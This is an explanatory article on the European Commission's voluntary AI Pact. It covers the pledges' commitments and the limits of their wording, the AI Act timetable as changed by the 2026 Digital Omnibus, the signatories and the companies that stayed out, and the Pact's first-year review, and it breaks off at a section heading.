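# The EU AI Pact: voluntary early compliance with the AI Act

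## What is the AI Pact, and why did the Commission create it?

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. It encourages organisations to prepare for the EU's AI Act before they must comply with it. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages, the last major ones in August 2028. The Commission set up the Pact to cover the years in between.

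The Pact has two pillars. Pillar I is an open network where organisations, called members, exchange advice. Pillar II is a set of written pledges for companies, and those that make them are called signatories. The first signatories, about 115 companies, signed on 25 September 2024. The latest figures in the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* are more than 3,200 members and more than 230 signatories. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to implement the AI Act, drafted the pledges and runs the scheme. On its page about the Pact, the Commission describes the pledges as "not legally binding".

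### The AI Act and its timetable

A company's duties under the AI Act depend mostly on what its AI is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal under strict conditions. The third level includes chatbots and deepfakes, where people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most AI in use falls into the fourth level, which carries no new duties.

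The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains, with examples, the two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The system may be a product that EU law already regulates, such as medical software, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses that Annex III of the Act lists under eight headings, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Lawyers often call these the stand-alone uses. The classification depends on the system's purpose rather than its technology, so software that filters job applications is high-risk even if it works the same way as a spam filter, which is not high-risk.

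The Act also divides duties between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The provider's duties are heavier. Before selling the tool, the developer must register it in a public EU database and put it through a conformity assessment, which covers areas such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bank must follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool's performance, assign a competent person to oversee it, and tell its employees beforehand if it uses the tool on them.

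The Act covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini, in a separate chapter. Their providers must document the models and respect copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as a model's use in large-scale cyberattacks.

Few companies could do all this immediately, and fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and 3% for breaches of most other obligations, according to the Commission's announcement of 1 August 2024, reproduced by the Portuguese trade portal Portugal Global in *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*. So the legislators separated the Act's entry into force, when it became law, from its application, when companies must obey it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates of application,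 and an earlier version of the page gives the dates the legislators first adopted.

| Rules | Application date as adopted | Application date as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and similar | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
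| Ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems, stand-alone uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The right-hand column reflects the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Commission proposed the regulation on 19 November 2025, the legislators adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Without it, the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses would have begun to apply six days later.

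The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider whose system conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Without those standards, it has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate data quality mean. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest.

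The postponement extended the Pact's life. The pledge text, which the EU AI Office (2024) published for the first signing, covers the period from when a company submits its pledges until the relevant parts of the Act apply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk uses were originally due to apply 24 months after the Act entered into force, and are now due to apply after 40. Since companies may sign until the Act applies in full, the Pact should now stay open until August 2028, a year longer than first planned. By contrast, the pledge on AI literacy was voluntary only briefly. Staff training, one of the three things every signatory promises, became a legal duty in February 2025, little more than four months after the first companies signed, though the Omnibus has since softened that duty.

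The legislators used one sentence of the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 178*, to encourage providers of high-risk AI systems to start complying voluntarily during the transitional period. The sentence does not mention deployers or the Pact, which by then had been in preparation for more than a year.

### From a meeting with Google to the first signatures

On 24 May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. Breton announced afterwards that they had agreed to work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact, since "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable". In *'We can't afford to wait'*, Liboreiro reported for the news channel Euronews that ChatGPT had taken off while the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, was still a draft.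 The Act could take up to three years to apply in full, including a grace period for companies. The American broadcaster VOA pointed out that the European Parliament and the member states had not yet started negotiating with each other.

The plan was still vague. Breton told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an intermediate rulebook with the "broad outlines" of the Act, and mentioned labelling AI systems as a possibility. He expected all the major companies to take part, European or not. Liboreiro thought that the Pact's voluntary nature would "inevitably limit its reach and effectiveness". The industry's mood was also mixed. On the day Breton spoke, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reuters that the company might consider leaving the European market if it could not comply with the Act.

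The Pact grew out of alarm in May 2023 about the new generation of large models, but the text that companies eventually signed deals mostly with transparency and high-risk AI systems. In a footnote, the EU AI Office explains that codes of practice will mostly handle the requirements on general-purpose AI models, and that companies should leave those requirements out of their pledges. The pledges cover chatbots and image generators built on such models, mainly through labelling, but not the models themselves.

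Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She promised to work with AI companies so they would commit early to the Act's principles, and cited the United States, where seven large technology companies had already agreed to voluntary rules on safety, security and trust (The Next Web, 2023).

The Commission followed with a formal invitation in November, a non-binding call for interest. It presented the call at the European AI Alliance Assembly, according to the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023). The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, lists that meeting in Madrid on 16 and 17 November. The text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, repeats Breton's reasons that the transitional period would delay some requirements and that generative AI was spreading quickly. The Commission planned to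 gather interested companies in the first half of 2024 to collect ideas for pledges. After the Act was adopted, it would "officially" launch the Pact and invite front-runners to publish their first pledges.

On 9 December 2023, when the Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Act, von der Leyen (2023) said around 100 companies were interested in the Pact. The call eventually drew responses from over 550 organisations, according to a July 2024 post on Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

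The pledges themselves came more slowly. According to a contemporary account by the law firm Covington, the Commission appealed to organisations on 6 May 2024, a month before the European Parliament elections, to put critical parts of the coming Act into practice and so curb the misuse of AI before the vote. The appeal can have had little to do with pledges, because the AI Office had not published even a draft of them by the time of the elections in June. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules*, reported for the news service MLex on 8 July that the Commission had postponed the workshops planned for June and July because of more urgent matters, with no new timetable beyond the autumn.

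Two weeks later, on 22 July, the draft appeared after all. Organisations had until 21 August to comment, a workshop was planned for 4 September, and the Commission hoped for the first signatories by October. On 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, Kroet reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* that some 700 companies had now shown interest.

Breton resigned from the Commission on 16 September, accusing von der Leyen of having pressed France to nominate somebody else (Liboreiro, *Breton quits as EU Commissioner, blames von der Leyen's 'questionable governance'*). Nine days later the Commission announced the first signatories. Its press release, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), gives no exact number, but Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reports 115, about one in six of the 700 interested companies.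 The others had not necessarily backed out, since a company could join the network in Pillar I to learn without ever meaning to pledge anything.

Because the Pact started gradually, accounts disagree about when it began. Covington and Privacy World date the launch to November 2023, the date of the call for interest. A month later, however, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* still described the launch as in the future. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) dates the launch to August 2024. This matches the Commission's announcement of 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, which refers to the Pact as already launched. No company had signed by either date. Companies signed the pledges on 25 September 2024, but the Commission celebrated the Pact's first anniversary in December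 2025, apparently counting from the publication of the companies' commitments rather than the signing.

### The two pillars

Pillar I is open to companies, non-profit organisations, academics, civil servants and anyone else interested. Members attend webinars where the AI Office explains the Act, what it will require of them and how to prepare. The seventh covered help for small companies, including regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new AI systems. Members can also share their internal policies and practices with the network, and the AI Office may publish them online if the member agrees. The Commission presents this as an exchange in which members learn more about their responsibilities and the AI Office learns what companies are doing and where they are having trouble.

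Pillar II is for providers and deployers of any size, from any country. The Commission calls their pledges "declarations of engagement". It says that each pledge lists concrete actions the company has begun or plans to take towards particular requirements of the Act, with a timeline, and that a company may work up to its goal in steps. Every signatory makes three core commitments, on AI governance, high-risk AI systems and staff literacy, and may add optional ones. Signatories also agree to let the AI Office publish their commitments and to report on the results after twelve months.

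In return, the Commission offers signatories help with preparations such as building internal processes, training staff and assessing their own systems. It also offers publicity, which it expects to make a company's safeguards more visible and credible. In its 2023 call for interest, the Commission also told front-runners that they would gain a "first-mover advantage". On its current page, it has replaced that phrase with a reference to fostering trustworthy AI.

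The Commission does not offer signatories any legal advantage. As the European Parliament's briefing explains, only harmonised standards can give a company the presumption that it complies with the Act, and the Pact is not a standard. When the high-risk duties take effect, in December 2027 and August 2028, signatories will have to meet the same requirements as companies that never signed.

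## What does a company promise when it signs?

The three-page document that companies sign is mostly a list of commitments. The EU AI Office (2024) divided them into three core commitments for every signatory and 17 optional ones, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for organisations that deploy them. A company can take on all, some or none of the optional commitments and add more later. It can sign even if it has no high-risk system on the EU market.

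### The three core commitments

Every signatory promises to adopt an AI governance strategy, which should "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and prepare it for the Act. The AI Office does not define such a strategy, so a company may decide whether to set up a committee, create an approval procedure for new tools or just write a policy. No article of the Act requires exactly this, but the closest is Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

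Signatories also promise to map the AI systems they provide or deploy in areas that the Act treats as high-risk. The Act does not require this inventory, but a company can hardly prepare for the high-risk rules without knowing which of its systems they will cover. Early signatories had to do this without official guidance, and the guidelines were still a draft at the end of June 2026 (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Omnibus then narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some companies may have to redo part of the work. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers and manufacturers to recheck their classifications.

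The last core commitment is to promote awareness and AI literacy among staff and anyone else who works with AI systems on the company's behalf. The training should suit their knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use AI, and the people the systems affect. Most of this wording comes from Article 4 of the Act.

### The optional commitments

The AI Office did not print article numbers beside the optional commitments, but most of them are easy to match with the Act.

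| Subject | Developers | Deployers | Articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; adopt policies to reduce them | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected | 9, 27 |
| Data | Develop policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | None | 10 |
| Logging | Build logging into all or certain systems | None | 12 |
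| Instructions | Tell deployers about proper use, capabilities, limitations and risks | None | 13 |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | 14, 26 |
| Chatbots and similar | Design them so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 50 |
| AI-generated content | Mark it in a detectable way; give deployers the means to label deepfakes and certain texts | Label deepfakes and certain texts | 50 |
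| Decisions about people | None | Explain harmful decisions that an AI system prepared, recommended or took | 26, 86 |
| Workplace | None | Inform affected workers and their representatives | 26 |

The "certain texts" are those that inform the public on matters of public interest. They need no label if a human has reviewed them and someone holds editorial responsibility for them, so a newspaper that edits its AI-drafted articles would not have to label them.

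The developers' commitments are mostly weaker than the law's requirements. Article 10 sets quality criteria that the data behind a high-risk system must meet, whereas a signatory promises to develop policies on data quality. Article 12 requires logging in every high-risk system, whereas a signatory may limit logging to "certain" systems.

On paper, several of the deployers' commitments go further than the law. Article 50 makes a chatbot's provider responsible for telling people they are talking to a machine, while under the Pact the deployer can promise to tell them too. The Act requires mainly public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights, as the heading of Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* indicates, but any deployer can pledge to map such risks. The difference is clearest for decisions about individuals. According to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's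 *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person has the right to an explanation if the deployer based a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects that person. The pledge isn't limited to those systems, and the company promises to inform people without being asked.

How much this adds in practice depends on how companies read the phrase "where relevant in light of future obligations", which introduces both lists. A deployer with no future obligation under Article 27 might conclude that the corresponding pledge does not apply to it.

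### How the wording limits the promise

Signatories agree to "make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, but they do not promise results, and they need to map high-risk systems only as far as is feasible. The optional commitments also require only "best efforts", and all of them apply only "to the extent feasible". The AI Office repeats that last phrase in the commitment on reducing risks, so a developer that chooses this commitment promises best efforts, where relevant and as far as feasible, to adopt policies aimed at reducing risks as far as feasible.

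The EU AI Office says the commitments use the words "contribute to" because some organisations cannot fulfil a commitment alone, given their place in the value chain. For example, an employer that buys a finished tool cannot add logging to it, but can ask the supplier to do so.

Some caution was reasonable in September 2024, before the first harmonised standards existed. But the wording also makes a pledge very hard to break. If a journalist found that a signatory's systems kept no logs, the company could reply that it had judged logging irrelevant or unfeasible, and nobody could use the text to prove it wrong.

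The European Commission describes the commitments more firmly than the signed text does. The text has none of the timelines that the Commission mentions on its page about the Pact, and it offers companies only an "opportunity" to tell the public "in general terms" how they will proceed. The page also omits the signed text's feasibility limit on the mapping exercise and adds "ethical and responsible AI development" to the commitment on staff literacy.

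The pledges create no legal obligations, so nobody can enforce them. According to TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up*, companies that break them face no penalty. A signatory that neglects its pledges risks its reputation if others find out.

The consultation in the summer of 2024 does not seem to have changed the basic design. Privacy World's summary of the July draft already includes the three core commitments and separate lists for developers and deployers. On 1 August Kroet reported that companies would comment on a new draft with "a broader scope of commitments", which may have been the July text or a later revision. The Commission says the final version reflects the comments it received, but does not list the changes.

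### What the pledges leave out

The largest omission is the rules on general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office left to codes of practice. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a separate voluntary code for providers of such models, covers documentation, copyright and systemic risks, and carries more legal weight than the Pact. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the legal effect of such codes as limited but confirms that providers can rely on one that the authorities have found adequate.

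The gaps for high-risk systems are less obvious. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain seven sets of requirements, and the pledges have counterparts for five of them: risk management, data, logging, instructions and human oversight. They have none for Article 11 (technical documentation) or Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). A signatory looking for risks might find security problems, but no pledge requires it to fix them to any standard. The pledges also don't mention conformity assessment, registration in the EU database, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents or the Act's banned practices.

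Deployers, too, will have duties that no pledge covers. Under the law as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must keep any of a high-risk system's logs that they control for at least six months. They must also stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Apart from cybersecurity, most of the missing duties would let outsiders check the company's work. Technical documentation, for instance, exists so that authorities can assess whether a system complies. A signatory could keep all its pledges on AI systems without showing a regulator any evidence.

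### When a pledge ends

Each pledge lasts only until the matching provision of the Act applies, so a signatory's commitments expire at different times. The commitment on AI literacy ended in February 2025, and most of the commitments on chatbots and AI-generated content ended in August 2026. Developers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2026 to mark their output, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties. The commitments on high-risk systems continue until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

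Two commitments are harder to date. The governance strategy has no matching article in the Act, so its natural limit is the day the Act applies in full. The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, because the Omnibus postponed only the main chapter on high-risk systems. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the right probably has little practical force, and the pledge may still be useful.

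Staff AI literacy is the only core commitment that has become law so far, and the law has since changed. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Summaries of the 2026 amendment conflict, partly because the Commission's proposal differed from the final text. According to the Council of the EU, the proposal would have made the Commission and the member states responsible for promoting literacy, instead of enforcing an unspecific duty on companies. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the proposal.

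The European Parliament and Council kept the AI literacy duty on companies but weakened it, citing the burden on them, particularly on smaller ones. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. In 2024 the Pact's signatories promised to "promote" literacy, which was less than Article 4 required from February 2025 and is roughly what it requires now. A company that signs today therefore promises little more on AI literacy than the law already requires.

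### An illustration: CV-screening software

An invented case illustrates the differences. A software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. Both have signed the Pact. Angene points out that such a tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The last row of the table assumes that the firm launches the tool, or significantly changes its design, after the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

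| | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Core commitments | Adopts an AI strategy, lists the tool as probably high-risk, trains its staff | Adopts an AI strategy, lists the tool as probably high-risk, trains its recruiters |
| Optional commitments, if it chooses them all | Looks for risks such as discrimination and tries to reduce them, adopts a policy on training data, adds logging, explains the tool's limits, makes human oversight possible | Maps the risks to applicants' rights, has somebody oversee the tool, informs affected workers and their representatives, explains harmful decisions to applicants |
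| The Act from December 2027 | Must meet the full requirements on all these points, and on documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity; must assess the tool's conformity, register it and report serious incidents | Must follow the instructions, give oversight to a competent person with authority, keep logs, inform affected workers and applicants, report serious incidents, and explain significant decisions on request |

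The core commitments alone would not change the hiring tool or anything an applicant would notice. Under the optional commitments, the software firm should test for bias and the employer should explain some rejections.

Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Under the optional commitments, the software firm should look for this bias, try to reduce it and warn the employer of the risk. Neither company promises to tell a regulator. Such a case could be a serious incident under the Act, because the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. An employer that identified such an incident would have to inform the software firm immediately, and then the authorities.

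Even the Act would not require an outside examiner to check the software before it is sold. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems may need such a check, so the software firm would do the conformity assessment itself.

If the firm puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to either company. The pledges would also end on that date, so a private employer could go on using an old CV-screening tool without being bound by either the pledges or the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

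### The report after twelve months

The promise to report is the only one that signatories make without "best efforts" or a similar reservation. Each company's report is due twelve months after the AI Office publishes its commitments, so the earliest reports were due in December 2025.

The Commission first planned to have companies report regularly on their progress, according to *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*, a post on Covington's Inside Privacy blog. Privacy World reported that the plans for Pillar II still included templates and monitoring schemes in July 2024. The signed text mentions neither and requires only one report, so the earliest signatories could finish reporting two years before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect.

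The Commission has also treated the report as voluntary. In *AI-pakten*, the Swedish version of its page from April 2025, it wrote that it would invite companies to report publicly, mainly to give insight into their progress. The pledge text does not specify what a report should contain, who should check it, or what happens if a company never submits one.

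## Who signed, who stayed out, and why?

### The signatories

The first signatories, in September 2024, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact* also names Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and Snap. Digitimes adds Samsung, Lenovo, Booking.com, Mastercard and two smaller language model developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* counted 116 companies and Agence Europe counted 115, probably because the Commission was already adding latecomers.

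Growth was fastest in the first few months. The European Commission's *Pacto para la IA*, the Spanish version of its page about the Pact, reports around 200 companies in April 2025. By December there were more than 230, with new ones joining every week, according to the Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Growth then slowed, and the Commission's list of 29 July 2026 has about 250 names, a few of which overlap. For example, the accounting firm PwC appears twice, through two national companies.

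The Commission's breakdown from December 2025 covers region, role and sector.

| | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| **Region** | EU 63%, United States 23%, elsewhere 14% |
| **Role** | Both provider and deployer 63%, deployer only 18%, provider only 14%, neither 5% |
| **Sector** | Software 37%, IT services 19%, cloud or telecoms 13%, industry or energy 12%, other 19% |

Nearly 70% of the signatories come from software, IT services, cloud computing or telecoms. Many of the Act's high-risk rules concern how banks, employers, schools and public authorities use AI, but these organisations are a small minority of signatories. Exceptions include the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the insurers Allianz and Generali.

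Some of the technology companies on the list work in fields that the Act treats as sensitive. Workday, Beamery and Bullhorn make recruitment software, and IDEMIA Public Security and Corsight AI work on biometric identification. For them, the promise to map high-risk systems concerns their main products. Other signatories make money from compliance. Credo AI, Saidot and Modulos sell tools for AI governance, and DEKRA and DNV sell testing and certification. A place on the Commission's list is useful advertising for these companies, though they may also have had other reasons for signing.

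### What signatories said they were joining for

The companies that explained their decision mostly said the Pact fitted what they already believed or did. Snap said it was joining because its "values and ongoing efforts" matched the Act's aim of supporting trustworthy AI (Kroet, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*). Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East, said the Pact's core priorities were in line with the company's mission and that it was proud to support them.

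OpenAI gave a fuller reason in an update to its *Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). It approved of the Pact's emphasis on literacy, adoption and governance, which it expected to help spread the benefits of AI widely. The Pact's first core commitment asks companies to foster the uptake of AI, which suits OpenAI because it sells AI.

Microsoft treated the Pact as a small part of a much larger programme. Its long blog post *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, written by Natasha Crampton and published on 15 January 2025, mentions the Pact in one sentence. Microsoft was already doing most of what the core commitments required. By the time of the post, it had surveyed its engineering teams for systems that might fall under the Act's bans and changed its contracts to stop customers from using its services for banned practices. It had also drafted its internal standard for responsible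 AI with an early version of the Act in mind.

In these statements, none of the three companies named anything it would change because it had signed. Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact* suggests another motive, that signatories hoped for a regulatory advantage. However, it quotes no signatory saying so, and the Pact offers no such advantage in law.

### Which optional commitments did they choose?

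The European Commission's lists of signatories from April 2025 and July 2026 contain only company names, so the public cannot tell from them which commitments each company made. Signatories agreed that the AI Office could publish the commitments they intended to meet, and the Commission refers to the "publication of their commitments" as something that has already happened. On the optional commitments, the Commission says only that more than half of the signatories took on at least some of them. It used the same "more than half" in its September 2024 press release, when there were half as many signatories.

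OpenAI wrote that it had signed up to "the three core commitments" and reproduced those three without mentioning any others. Microsoft also wrote that it was among the first to sign up to the three core commitments. This suggests that both companies stopped there, at least at first. Google's choice is less clear. Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the day before the ceremony that Google would sign, and the Commission's list confirms that it did, but neither shows what, if anything, it promised beyond the core commitments.

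This matters most for transparency, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer chatbots and image generators, the products that the optional labelling commitments address. The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft did not promise to label deepfakes, and there is no evidence either way for Google. Anyone who read in September 2024 that the three companies had joined a pact covering deepfakes could easily have assumed that they had made that promise.

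### The companies that stayed out

Meta's absence attracted the most attention. On 24 September 2024, the day before the ceremony, a spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules and was focusing on its "compliance work under the AI Act at this time". In the full statement, which Neowin took from Politico, Meta added that it did not rule out joining the pact "at a later stage".

Journalists described Meta's answer in very different ways. The headline of Reuters' *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024) stays close to what Meta said. Bloomberg used "spurns", The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* used "snub", and Neowin and Bustamante both used "refuse". Bustamante writes that X, Meta and Apple were sceptical about the EU's AI laws and decided not to sign, but quotes none of them. The same article says that signatories must stop using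 certain biometric systems, but the pledges contain no such requirement.

Meta did not quite refuse to sign the Pact in 2024, but its reason for not signing was weak. The core commitments involve little beyond identifying high-risk systems and training staff, which a company preparing for the Act has to do anyway. Meta was still not on the list of signatories on 29 July 2026, almost two years later.

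Apple said even less, and AppleInsider's *Apple, Meta ignore EU artificial intelligence regulatory initiative for now* states that the company had yet to give a reason. According to Neowin, Politico reported that Apple was working directly with the EU authorities but had not signed, which doesn't explain why it couldn't do both. Neowin speculated that Apple and Meta might face delayed launches or tougher oversight in Europe for not joining, but the Pact gives regulators no power over companies that stay out.

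Mistral, the French developer of language models, was the most prominent European company missing from the list. ETCentric cites the news site TechCrunch as saying that Mistral had been among the AI Act's fiercest critics, but Mistral itself is not known to have said why it did not sign. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is not known to have given a reason either, and ETCentric and Digitimes mention it only as absent.

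The chipmaker Nvidia and the social media platforms TikTok and X also did not sign in 2024. None of them gave a reason in the coverage. Any of the non-signatories may have joined the open network in Pillar I, whose members the Commission does not name on its page about the Pact.

The Commission did not criticise the companies that had not signed. Its spokesperson Thomas Régnier, whom Bustamante quotes, said that it urged all companies to sign and expected more to do so over time, but that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions". The July 2026 list had about 60 names that were not there in April 2025, including the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks, the ferry operator Brittany Ferries and the British Standards Institution. But Meta, Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, Nvidia, TikTok and X were still missing.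 The Commission warns that new signatories may not appear on the list immediately, so it could omit a company that signed very recently, but is unlikely to omit one that signed in 2024 or 2025.

### Does signing show support for the law?

The companies' later decisions don't fit a division between signatories that accept the AI Act and non-signatories that resist it. Since 2024, AI companies have had three more chances to take a public position: the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, an open letter the same month in favour of pausing the Act, and a second code in 2026 on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

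| Company | AI Pact | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Letter asking for a pause | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Anthropic | No | Signed | No | Signed |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | No | No | No | Signed |
| Airbus | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| Apple | No | No | No | No |

Some of the entries mean little. Nobody would expect OpenAI to sign a letter from European companies, and the Code of Practice is for companies that provide general-purpose models, which Airbus doesn't do.

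Anthropic and Mistral stayed out of the Pact, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them among the Code's 21 full signatories. Only nine of those 21 companies also signed the Pact. Elon Musk's AI company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The Code covers only general-purpose models, which the Pact leaves out. The Commission also promises companies that follow the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, a bigger reward than the Pact offers. A company can want those benefits without liking the law, so signing the Code doesn't prove support for it either.

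Meta comes closest to consistent opposition, but its reasons changed. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports that when Meta turned down the Code, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers. Meta had raised no such objections to the Pact ten months earlier, and Kaplan's objections to the Code cannot explain its decision on a different document. A year after rejecting the first Code, Meta signed the second. The European Commission (2026) lists it with Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that had signed by the end of July 2026, just before the marking obligations began to apply.

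Airbus had signed the Pact by April 2025, but in July its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, signed a letter calling for a two-year delay to the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published the letter under the title "Stop the Clock". The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that guidelines and standards were still in development. Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral, which later signed the Code of Practice.

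Airbus, Dassault Systèmes, Mirakl and Parloa signed both the Pact and the letter asking for more time. Airbus and the software companies Dassault Systèmes and Mirakl had joined the Pact by April 2025. Parloa, a German company that makes AI agents for customer service, joined later, possibly after the letter. These companies account for only four of the 58 names now under the letter, but that doesn't show that Pact members were keener on the law than other businesses, because only a tiny fraction of European companies had signed the Pact.

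A company can sign both the Pact and the letter without contradicting itself. The Pact asks companies to prepare for the Act, and a company that has started preparing may be the first to notice that the standards it needs do not exist yet. The letter also expressed support for trustworthy AI and called for simpler, more practical regulation, so it was not asking the EU to abandon the Act.

The Commission at first rejected the request. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the Commission kept to the timetable despite pressure from industry. Four months later, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, offering the letter's signatories a delay to the high-risk rules but not to the rules on general-purpose models.

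## Has the Pact changed what companies do?

Most of the evidence comes from the signatories themselves, through a short review that the European Commission published on 15 December 2025. By then the Pact had 3,265 members and more than 230 signatories, and the AI Office had held seven webinars that drew over 36,000 views. Signatories had also sent the office 105 reports about their first year. According to the review, all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments.

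Companies made the most progress on AI literacy, running awareness campaigns and training programmes and writing guidelines for everyday use of AI. Many adapted tools and procedures they had built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and larger companies shared expertise with start-ups. The Commission adds that many participants did more than they had promised, or did it sooner, often after hearing what others were doing.

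The signatories also said they needed standards and guidance in time to use them, and found it hard to work out how the AI Act interacts with other laws. Some struggled to make their staff and partners aware of the Act, or to balance innovation with compliance. Others worried about how AI would develop and how regulators would treat it.

*AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) describes the Brussels event where the AI Office presented these results. Lam works for Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that signed the Pact early. Participants cited research from the London School of Economics in which employees gained about five hours a week from AI tools alone, and eleven hours if they also had training. Lam found this one of the most striking points. It is a good reason to train staff, but little evidence that the training protects anyone. The Pact's first core commitment combines the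 uptake of AI with preparation for the Act, so a company can make progress on half of it just by using more AI.

### How much the figures can tell

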